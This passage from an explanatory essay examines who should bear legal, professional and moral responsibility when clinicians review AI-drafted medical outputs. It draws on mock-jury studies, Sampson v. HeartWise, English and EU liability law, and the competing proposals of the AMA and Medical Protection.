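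Because patients must prove harm, most careless reviews never lead to a claim. Most people labeled allergic to penicillin are not allergic, so a doctor could sign penicillin prescriptions for dozens of them without reading the prescriptions and harm nobody. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how well clinicians review.

Small changes in the facts can decide the claim against the doctor:

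| What happened before the reaction | Claim against the doctor |
|---|---|
| The allergy was on file and the doctor did not look | Strong |
| Nobody had recorded the allergy and the doctor did not ask | Strong, if experts agree that a reasonable doctor would have asked |
| The doctor asked, and the patient said she had no allergies | Weak |
| The software warned of the allergy, and the doctor dismissed the warning without checking | Strong |
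| The doctor dismissed the warning because the patient had recently taken amoxicillin safely | Weak |

In the last two rows, the doctor overrides a correct output. That decision is wrong, but it is negligent only if it was unreasonable given what he knew or should have known. By the same test, a doctor who accepts a wrong output is not negligent if a careful colleague would also have accepted it.

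### Blame for accepting and blame for overriding

Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists, thinks this protection is too weak. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes its argument that clinicians face the same dilemma as the endocrinologist. They may face a negligence claim if they reject an appropriate output, and if they follow an inappropriate one, they risk becoming a "liability sink", a person who bears the legal blame for a system's error but has little control over the system.

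In both situations, the doctor's legal defence is that he acted reasonably. In practice, he has to defend the decision long afterwards, before people who know how the case ended, and often with little evidence of his reasoning beyond a log entry. A log showing that he signed three seconds after the draft appeared is evidence against him.

In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who consult a chatbot document why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is sensible for a difficult diagnosis, but a doctor with 150 messages to answer could not do it for each one without losing the time that the AI drafts were supposed to save.

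### When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed

Jurors may judge an override more harshly than an ordinary mistake. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* on 22 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The participants were 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. They read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. In one case the patient had a brain bleed and suffered irreversible brain damage, and in the other the patient had lung cancer and died. The researchers varied what the AI had found.

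When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. Both shares were lower when the AI had missed it too. These percentages are the total share who blamed the radiologist, including many people who would have blamed him without any AI, so they don't measure the AI's effect. Still, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI at all.

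The participants had some reason to react this way, because a radiologist who rejects a correct warning has had an extra chance to avoid the harm. How much blame he deserves depends on the rate of false warnings, and some participants received that rate.

The study used two error rates. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong. If a hypothetical tool flags 100 scans and 50 of them are normal, the rate is 50%, and a radiologist who dismisses one of those flags is not obviously careless. The false omission rate is the share of the scans the AI clears that contain an abnormality. If that rate is low and the AI also missed the bleed, a juror may conclude that the bleed was hard to see. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist.

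A hospital that measures its tool's error rates can therefore help its doctors in court as well as in the clinic. The endocrinologist could use the false discovery rate to explain why she didn't order a biopsy.

### Reading the scan twice

A later experiment tested whether radiologists can protect themselves from liability by changing how they work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient whose radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In one version the radiologist interpreted the scan once, with the AI's result available, and in the other he interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it. He reached the same wrong conclusion each time.

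Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, and 53% thought so when he read it twice. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. Participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for the extra effort, since the second reading made no difference to the patient.

Hospitals might adopt double reading for its legal benefit without making patients safer, because the trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear advantage in having clinicians assess a case first. A second reading also takes time, which Bettelheim notes radiologists may not have.

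### What mock juries can and cannot show

The experiments' main strength is random assignment. The groups read nearly identical stories, so differences between their verdicts must come from what the researchers changed or from chance. Real lawsuits differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show the effect of any one difference as clearly.

The experiments measured individual opinions, so the percentages do not predict how often radiologists would lose in court. A real jury hears opposing experts and a judge's instructions, and then deliberates. In many US courts, all or nearly all jurors must agree. If each of 12 jurors independently had a 72.9% chance of siding with the patient, only about 2% of juries would be unanimous for the patient before deliberating, so the discussion matters a great deal. Many claims also settle or end before trial. In England, judges decide clinical negligence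 claims without a jury.

Every story also involved a radiologist who had missed a real abnormality, so the results do not show how jurors would treat one who followed a false alarm and put a patient through a needless biopsy. If jurors were much more forgiving of that mistake, doctors would have a legal reason to accept doubtful flags. Bernstein fears this kind of "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order extra scans and examinations that raise costs and worry patients.

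The findings may affect care even if they overstate the risk in court, because hospitals' decisions about AI depend on what lawyers and managers expect a jury to do. Brian Sheppard, a Seton Hall University law professor who co-wrote the double-reading study, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that the findings could help hospitals decide whether to buy an AI product, how doctors should work with it and whether to settle a case.

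### The claim against the hospital

In the allergy example, the woman could also sue the hospital. If the doctor is its employee, the hospital is normally liable for his negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. She has to prove the same things as before, but if she succeeds, the hospital has to pay. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, and in those cases the hospital may argue that it is not liable for their mistakes.

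She could also claim that the hospital itself was negligent. It might have bought the tool without testing it, failed to train the doctor, or given him too many drafts to review properly. Her most promising claim is that the hospital ran an AI prescribing tool without a fixed allergy check. Her allergy was on the list, so a working check would have caught the penicillin. If nobody had recorded the allergy, a check would have made no difference, and she would need to rely on a different failure by the hospital.

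In such a claim, the court would examine the conditions under which the doctor reviewed the output, as critics of clinician review want. The claim also takes more work to prove, because the claimant's lawyers would need purchasing documents, training records and the software's logs, most of which the hospital holds.

### The claim against the developer

The woman never dealt with the company that made the software, so in a negligence claim she first has to persuade a court that the company owed her a duty of care. She then has to prove that it was careless in designing, testing or describing the tool, and that its carelessness contributed to her injury. The company will point out that a doctor made the final decision and could have stopped the drug by reading one line of the record.

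If the developer blames the doctor for missing the error, the patient's best answer is that published research on automation bias made the doctor's failure foreseeable. A company that relies on a reviewer to catch its model's errors can expect some to get through. More than one party can be at fault for the same injury, so the doctor's negligence does not automatically excuse the developer.

Under product liability, she would have to show that the software was defective, and a single wrong output may not be enough. Her expert could use the *RxEval* result to argue that repeating the allergy list in the prompt would have made the tool safer. The company's expert could reply that an LLM's answers vary, so nobody can know whether that change would have prevented this error. US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

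### The heart screening in Alabama

The best-known American decision on a software company's liability for a reviewed medical output is Sampson v. HeartWise, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided on 26 May 2023. HeartWise had developed a heart-screening program and licensed it to a clinic in Albertville owned by two family doctors. The clinic's staff carried out up to 31 tests, and HeartWise's employees in Texas entered the results into software. This was an older kind of software than today's LLMs, and it applied fixed protocols to report each result as normal or abnormal.

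Joshua Sampson, 29, went to the clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The report listed his heart ultrasound measurements as normal. One of the doctors testified that he did not believe anyone had interpreted the images themselves before Sampson died. The same doctor had read Sampson's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal, but a cardiologist testifying for the family said its quality was too poor to interpret. At a follow-up visit, a nurse practitioner essentially told Sampson he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

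His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death, and the trial judge ruled for all the defendants before a trial. The Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling, as the opinion published in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* sets out:

| Accusation | HeartWise | The clinic and its doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Ruling for HeartWise upheld | Claim revived |
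| Fraud | Claim revived | Ruling for the clinic upheld (no claim against the doctors) |

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement did say that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court relied on it when deciding who was responsible for which tasks. But the court also had other reasons, and HeartWise still faced the fraud claim.

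The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols. Alicia Sampson lost the negligence claim against the company partly because she had not accused it of failing at either task and had no evidence that it had. She accused it of misreading the tests and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, which were the doctors' responsibilities. On appeal she argued that the program's design was negligent, but neither her complaint nor her experts had said so. One of the experts testified that the program suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29. Claims about medical care also fell under a state malpractice law that both sides agreed did not cover HeartWise.

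The decision therefore protects developers less than a one-line summary suggests. The woman with the allergy could claim that the tool failed to account for a fact in its input, a fault within the company's control, and could bring an expert to prove it. She might still lose, but the Alabama court did not rule out that kind of claim.

The revived fraud claim also matters for how companies describe their products. HeartWise's brochure promised a "comprehensive screening", but the company argued in court that its program was only a tool for doctors, like an X-ray. The court found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Sampson had relied on the company's website when he chose the clinic. It did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused his death.

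The court also did not decide whether the doctors were negligent. It revived the negligence claim because the doctors had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it. Two of the nine judges would not have revived it because they thought Alicia Sampson should have raised the mistake in the trial court first. The decision is binding only in Alabama.

### England: the hospital may have to pay

England has no comparable decision yet, but it has detailed guidance in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce published the final version in July 2026. It isn't binding, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects courts to find it persuasive.

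The taskforce sees no need for a new theory of fault. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or be sued. English courts will judge a doctor who uses one by the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the doctor's actions. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. No responsible body of doctors would support prescribing a penicillin without checking for allergies, so the woman's claim against her doctor would be strong in England too.

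The taskforce also considers how well the professional understood the tool. According to Clyde & Co, a doctor who did not understand it well enough will find it harder to show reasonable care. This standard could be hard to meet for an LLM, since hardly any clinician could explain its inner workings. A sensible court would presumably ask instead whether the doctor knew the tool's common errors and limits.

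A doctor might also be negligent for not using a good tool. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is effective at finding cancerous tumours. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* predicts that the standard of care will change as such tools become more capable and common. For now, this risk is probably small in most fields, because a responsible body of doctors still works without AI.

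Fotheringham and Smith argue in *Accidental injustice* that, because of the structure of English negligence law, clinicians alone would probably be held negligent when healthcare AI harms a patient. The taskforce's final statement gives patients a stronger basis for claiming against the hospital. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, meaning that it remains responsible even if someone else carries out the task. According to Clyde & Co, a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective.

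The law is less clear when nobody was careless. Suppose the woman's allergy was on file, but a summarising tool that had proved reliable in thorough testing left it out, and a reasonable doctor would have relied on the summary. Mishcon de Reya understands the taskforce to say that the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. Clyde & Co expects the defendant to argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, so there was no breach of duty and the claim fails. Clyde & Co may have had the clinician in mind rather than the hospital. But even a hospital's non-delegable duty has traditionally been a duty to make sure that someone takes reasonable care, and software cannot take care in the legal sense. An English court will have to decide whether a bad output can breach that duty when no person was careless.

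### Proving the cause in England

A patient in England also has to prove what would probably have happened with proper care. If she claims that the doctor misused an LLM or should have used one, she may need to show what it would have answered. That can be difficult when answers vary between runs or the company has since replaced the model. Law Gazette reports that the statement anticipates possible "liability gaps" over causation when autonomous systems make decisions. Hospitals could narrow these gaps by storing each input and output with the model version that produced it.

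When several parties' failures combine to cause one injury, the patient may be unable to show that any one of them was decisive. English courts sometimes accept proof that a party's breach made a "material contribution" to the damage, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI from this approach. For the woman with the recorded allergy, either a better tool or a more careful doctor would have prevented the reaction, so each failure was a cause on the ordinary test and she doesn't need to rely on material contribution.

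Her compensation could be lower if she was partly at fault, for example if the doctor asked about allergies and she knowingly gave a false answer. But few patients would hide an allergy, and she could hardly be at fault for not checking an LLM's proposal she never saw.

### When an English patient sues the developer

A developer may owe patients a duty of care in English law. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that, in the taskforce's view, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes in autonomous mode. A company whose software only drafts a prescription is therefore less likely to be liable than one whose software issues it. This gives developers a legal reason to keep a clinician in the loop, even if the clinician catches few errors.

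The company that built the prescribing tool may have licensed its LLM from another firm. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce does not expect developers of general-purpose models to be liable, as a rule, for harm they could not have foreseen. A developer that advertises its model to hospitals would struggle to argue that harm to a patient was unforeseeable.

Product liability is the easier route in principle, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. But the taskforce thinks the Act typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Mills & Reeve explains that software supplied alone, or as an online service, is unlikely to count as "goods". A patient injured by an AI defect could therefore use the Act if the AI was built into a scanner, but probably not if the same error came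 from a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

If the hospital pays the woman, it can try to recover some of the money from the developer. It may have a contract that requires the developer to cover such losses, or it may ask a court to divide the compensation between them under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. How much the developer pays may depend on the terms the hospital's lawyers negotiated before anyone used the tool.

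### The EU: software becomes a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive has removed the distinction that protects suppliers of standalone software in England. It treats software, including AI, as a product whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the directive with the taskforce's approach. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Tools already on sale remain under the older rules.

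If the woman with the allergy lived in an EU country and the tool was new enough for the directive to apply, she would have to prove that the software was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The developer could not reduce its liability to her by arguing that someone else, such as a doctor who failed to check, also contributed to the harm, or by limiting that liability in a contract. Both defences could help a developer elsewhere. A clause like the one in HeartWise's licence would not remove her claim, although the developer could still cite it to show how it expected doctors to use the tool.

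Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused her harm, if she shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

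The hardest issue would probably be whether the tool was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer would argue that everyone knows LLMs make mistakes, that its instructions told doctors to check every prescription, and that a tool sold for use under review should be judged together with that review. The woman could reply that courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and that busy doctors will predictably sign some drafts unchecked. A tool may well be defective if it proposes a penicillin for a patient with a recorded severe allergy when a fixed check could have prevented this. Her argument would be much harder if the allergy had never been recorded.

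The directive leaves the doctor's own liability to each country's law. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. A patient who sues a doctor or hospital for a careless review therefore still depends on national rules, which differ across the EU.

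## Who should answer for the error

Under existing law, the woman with the recorded penicillin allergy has a strong claim against her doctor and harder ones against the hospital and the developer. Doctors' organisations in the United States and Britain want to change that. Her case becomes a fair test of their proposals if we add that the doctor had 60 AI drafts to sign in an hour, that the hospital required him to use the tool, and that the developer supplied it without a fixed check against the allergy list.

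### Three kinds of responsibility

Answering for an error can mean any of three things. Legal liability is a duty to compensate the patient. Professional accountability is a duty to explain the decision to the patient and to a regulator with power over the clinician's licence. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame.

Blame, a duty to compensate, and a duty to explain what happened can each exist without the others. A hospital that has to pay for an employee's mistake may not be to blame for it. A doctor who signs penicillin prescriptions without reading them and harms nobody owes no compensation, but he has behaved badly, and a medical board could discipline him. If a doctor asks about allergies, the patient mistakenly says she has none, and the penicillin he prescribes harms her, he owes her an honest account of what happened but no money.

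People often use an argument for one kind of responsibility to support another. For example, patients have good reason to want an explanation from the doctor who treated them, but that doesn't determine who should pay.

### Knowledge and control

Aristotle excused people who acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Philosophers still usually hold that a person is to blame only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. Knowledge and control both come in degrees, so a person has a poor excuse if they could easily have found out what they didn't know or resisted the pressure they were under.

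Some reviewers can't see what the software based its output on. In an AMA example reported by Bettelheim, the software makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. A physician in that position lacks the knowledge that blame requires. Her excuse is weaker if the missing result is in a patient record she can open, because she can check the record without seeing the model's inputs.

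A doctor with an hour to review 60 drafts may have all the facts needed to catch an error but no time to use them. If a careful review takes two minutes, the doctor can properly check only 30 drafts, and it is partly luck whether the dangerous one is among them. The manager who set that workload deserves much of the blame. But the doctor still chooses how to spend the time, and reading an allergy entry takes a few seconds, so time pressure is a better excuse for missing an obscure drug interaction than for missing a recorded penicillin allergy.

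Clinicians also lose control when they are ordered to follow an alert. A nurse who starts fluids because the protocol requires it, and has no reason to suspect danger, is hardly to blame. Hart did see the danger, so if he had obeyed the charge nurse anyway, the order would have only partly excused him. The person who insisted after hearing his warning would have been more at fault.

One person's blame for an error does not have to reduce another's. A manager can be fully to blame for an impossible workload without making a careless doctor any less to blame. Compensation does have to be divided, because every dollar one party pays reduces what the others owe.

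### The case for the clinician

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, is the most important institution arguing that physicians should answer for the error. "Emphasizing human accountability" is one of six themes in its guidance (FSMB, 2024). According to JD Supra, the FSMB calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm.

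An injured patient needs an identifiable person who owed her a duty of care and can tell her what happened. Without one, she may face several organisations that each blame another. According to Medical Brief, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen expects this in AI cases and warns that the parties' contracts may already have shifted the liability. Patients also seem to want a person in this role. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a human did a final review. Patients who accept AI on that condition presumably expect the reviewer to read the output.

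These are good arguments for professional accountability, but weaker arguments for making the clinician pay. The doctor can explain to the patient why he didn't look at the allergy entry, and the hospital can compensate her. He can't explain everything she may want to know, such as why the software proposed a penicillin.

JD Supra reports that the FSMB wants closer scrutiny of physicians as tools come nearer to practising medicine, with administrative tasks rated low risk and clinical decision support rated high risk. This scale accounts for danger to patients but not for how much time or information the physician had. In October 2026 the FSMB convened a group to draft recommendations on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision. If no physician saw the case, holding "the physician" accountable does not identify who should answer for an error.

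### Crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described how blame for a failure can fall on the wrong person, a human operator who had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technical system's reputation.

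One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them little practice for taking back control.

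In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues argue that review can reduce the clinician's role to a quick sense check while leaving her liable for a recommendation she neither fully understands nor controls. They also worry about the distress of clinicians who have harmed a patient and the loss of time to discuss what patients want.

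A clinician can be a liability sink or a moral crumple zone without being both. A hospital doctor whose employer pays the claim is not a liability sink, but she may still be a moral crumple zone if the newspapers name only her.

Both ideas depend on the person having had little control, so neither covers every reviewer who misses an error. They fit the endocrinologist with the unexplained cancer warning well. They only partly fit the doctor who didn't read the allergy entry, because he could have stopped the drug with the information on his screen. He couldn't control the number of drafts or the missing check.

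### Sharing responsibility by role

A second position gives each party responsibility for its own work. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* sets out one version:

- Developers answer for design, data, performance claims and disclosure of known limits.
- Hospitals answer for choosing the tool, testing it locally, fitting it into the working day and training staff.
- Clinicians answer for using it appropriately, checking it in proportion to the risk, and recording why they relied on it or overrode it.

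This fits the conditions for blame better than a rule that always holds only the clinician responsible. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by an IT services company, divides responsibility similarly and leaves the clinician professionally responsible for the final decision. But it concedes that clinicians are difficult to hold accountable for defects deep in a system if they can't see how confident the system is.

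The drawback is that the patient may have to prove different failures by three parties. Cohen points out that patients could struggle to get information about how the software works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused the harm. One remedy is to let the patient collect the full amount from any party at fault and leave that party to recover the others' shares. England already has such a rule, while many US states have restricted theirs.

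Contracts can also undo a fair division of responsibility. In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, Texas psychiatrist Erin Silvertooth (2026) quotes a clause typical of terms of service: "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." She spent two years on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board, which examined what physicians knew and documented and what a prudent colleague would have done. No panel asked about the software's terms, she writes, so the disclaimer protected only the company. She suggests that clinicians read each disclaimer as a task, so that "Output may contain errors" means the clinician has to find them.

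### Making the developer or the hospital answer

A third position is that whoever can most easily prevent an error should bear most of the responsibility for it. A developer that adds an allergy check protects patients at every hospital that uses the tool, whereas a careful doctor protects only his own patients. Earlier AMA principles, reported by Nashville Medical News, place liability on the party best placed to know an AI system's risks and avert harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that this party will often not be the physician, and that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided".

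The hospital is the better target when the danger comes from how staff have to use the tool. The hospital decides whether to connect the allergy list to the tool, how many drafts doctors must sign and whether they may refuse to use it. California has moved in this direction with a law, due to take effect in January 2027, that will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, conclude that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will answer for how AI behaves in patient care.

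Neither the developer nor the hospital should answer for every error. A developer does not control a hospital's staffing, and a hospital may be unable to find a fault in a model it bought. If either always paid regardless of what the doctor did, it would also pay for errors that only the doctor could have prevented, such as failing to ask about an allergy nobody had recorded.

### What the AMA proposes

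The AMA published two frameworks and a policy in less than a month. The first framework, dated 13 October 2026, covers agentic AI that performs clinical functions. In it, the AMA asks healthcare providers to assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Two of these criteria, control and knowledge, are the usual conditions for blame.

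The AMA's liability framework followed on 29 October. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, it gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, and the AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of the AI's development and use is beyond their control. The AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such a clause makes one party to a contract cover the other's losses, so a hospital or practice could have to pay for the developer's mistake.

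On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy that goes further in protecting physicians. Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* report these demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended.
- Physicians should have protection when they choose not to use a tool or decline to follow its recommendation.
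- The vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective product harms a patient.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular product should answer for harmful errors that result.

Compulsory insurance would help patients most, since a judgment against a bankrupt start-up is worth nothing. Disclosing error rates would help doctors and courts.

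The two protections for physicians are harder to assess. The second would help the endocrinologist with the cancer warning. If it means only that disregarding software is not negligent in itself, it would change little and do little harm. If it barred every claim over a rejected output, some patients would have nobody to sue. For example, a patient whose doctor carelessly dismissed a correct warning could not sue the doctor, and would have no defect claim against the software's maker because the product worked properly.

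The AMA also wants physicians to keep the final decision. Its August framework with the Digital Medicine Society holds them ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Medical Economics reports that a speaker on an AMA panel went further, calling physicians "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The positions are compatible if physicians answer for their own judgement and companies answer for defects. But if physicians claim the authority to decide, they can't reasonably refuse responsibility for a decision because software suggested it.

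### What Medical Protection proposes

The Medical Protection Society asked for law reform in a June 2026 report. According to Phillips, the organisation fears that doctors will have to answer for the results of AI scribes, automated documentation and triage algorithms, as well as for treatment recommendations.

Its main legal criticism is that English product liability law excludes standalone software, which Europe's reformed rules cover. Closing this gap would make it easier for a patient to claim against the developer and give them less reason to focus on the doctor, though doctors could still be liable.

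Phillips, a lawyer at the firm Marks & Clerk, has some sympathy with this but defends negligence law because a court can examine everyone's conduct. It could find fault both with a hospital that deployed a tool irresponsibly and with a manufacturer that exaggerated the tool's effectiveness. That flexibility leaves doctors and hospitals uncertain about the standard they must meet. Phillips suggests that professional bodies could reduce the uncertainty by stating what a reasonable doctor does before accepting an AI's decision, because courts take such guidance into account.

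### Replies from the other parties

Both organisations speak for doctors. The AMA's members would face fewer claims under its policy, and Medical Protection's business is defending doctors against claims. The argument about control still deserves consideration, but their interest is a reason to examine any proposal that protects doctors without giving patients another way to get compensation.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because opaque models make flaws hard to find, according to Bettelheim. That is fair when a flaw is hidden in the model, but it doesn't excuse a hospital that gives a doctor one minute to review each draft. The AMA's 2024 policy treats hospital governing bodies and medical staff as accountable to each other, and calls for staff to help choose AI tools from the start, according to HealthExec's *Medical staff must have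 a say in what AI is adopted*. Doctors with a real say in the choice would have more control, and so a weaker claim to be mere liability sinks.

AdvaMed, the trade group for US device makers, has asked the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The request concerns regulation rather than compensation, but less monitoring would mean less evidence of defects, and injured patients would need that evidence under any system that makes developers pay.

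Phillips points out that patients don't choose the tool, and that its supplier may be insolvent or in another country. Protecting doctors from liability could therefore leave an injured patient worse off unless the hospital or an insurer has to pay instead.

### Would liability make reviewers more careful?

Supporters of personal liability expect doctors who could be sued to review AI outputs more closely, while opponents expect them to defer to the AI and order unneeded tests. No published experiment seems to have varied clinicians' liability for AI errors and measured how many errors they caught, but research from other fields gives each side some support.

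*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports a laboratory study in which people worked with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Because they expected to have to explain themselves rather than be sued, the result is better evidence for professional accountability than for liability.

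Frakes and Gruber studied the US military health system in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals, while their dependants could. The results suggested that immunity from lawsuits lowered inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The study did not involve AI, but it suggests that fear of lawsuits can lead clinicians to provide extra care of little benefit.

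The worry about deference can be put as a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that an AI warning is right, *R* the cost to the doctor of rejecting a right warning, and *A* the cost to her of accepting a wrong one. Rejecting the warning is in her own interest only if

p·R < (1 − p)·A, or p < A/(A + R)

Suppose a missed cancer would be nine times as bad for the doctor as a needless biopsy. She will then reject a warning only if she thinks the chance of cancer is below 10%. If a missed cancer is only four times as bad for the patient as a needless biopsy, the threshold that is best for the patient is 20%. If the chance is between 10% and 20%, fear of liability will lead her to favour a biopsy the patient would be better off without. Doctors have some reason to expect a high *R*, because the mock jurors judged radiologists harshly for missing what an AI had flagged.

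A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed allergy has reason to read the allergy entry, which helps patients. But the doctor also has reason to follow the entry without checking whether it is correct, because a patient is unlikely to sue over a later infection linked to a second-choice antibiotic. Liability for missed allergies could therefore prevent some fatal reactions while still keeping many patients off penicillins they could safely take.

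The threat of a lawsuit also can't give a doctor more than one minute for a review, but the hospital can. Suppose that unread allergy entries lead to one serious injury every two years, each requiring $1 million in compensation, and that a fixed check costs $50,000 a year. A hospital that pays the compensation, an average of $500,000 a year, has an obvious reason to buy the check. If its doctors' insurers pay instead, the hospital saves nothing by buying it.

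The best objection to full immunity is that doctors with nothing at stake might read even less. But money is seldom a doctor's main stake now. Insurers pay most US malpractice claims, and in England the NHS pays claims against its hospital doctors. Those doctors still answer to their employers and to the General Medical Council, which can remove their licence to practise. Making hospitals pay the claims would leave that accountability in place.

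Liability may also affect whether doctors use AI at all. The AMA says that concerns about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt the tools. The AMA treats this hesitation as a problem to solve, but it harms patients only if the tool would have improved their care.

### One missed allergy under each position

The positions lead to different results for the woman with the brain injury:

| Who answers | Who pays her | What probably changes for the next patient |
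|---|---|---|
| The clinician | The doctor's insurer or employer | This doctor reads allergy entries, but the workload and the tool may stay the same |
| Each party by role | All three, in shares that they may dispute | Each has a reason to correct its own failure |
| Mainly the developer | The developer or its insurer | Every hospital may get an allergy check, but the doctor still has a minute per draft |
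| The hospital that required the tool | The hospital | The hospital can add the check, cut the workload or drop the tool |

Under the AMA's November policy, the doctor's protection would depend largely on the words "as intended". If the developer's instructions told doctors to compare each draft with the record, this doctor did not use the tool as intended and might lose that protection. If clicking "sign" counts as intended use, the policy would protect a doctor who read nothing. The policy's demand about required tools would still hold the hospital responsible. A law based on the policy would have to define intended use by what a doctor could realistically do in the time the hospital gave him.

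In this case the hospital has the weakest excuse, because it required the tool, set the workload and could have insisted on an allergy check. It should compensate the woman first and then recover a share from the developer. The doctor could have read one line before signing, so he should still explain to her why he signed, and a medical board should be free to ask whether he usually signs without reading.

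If nobody had recorded the allergy, and the woman had arrived unconscious and in urgent need of an antibiotic, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, though her injury would be just as severe. New Zealand compensates many injuries from medical treatment without requiring proof of fault, and considers the clinician's conduct in separate proceedings.
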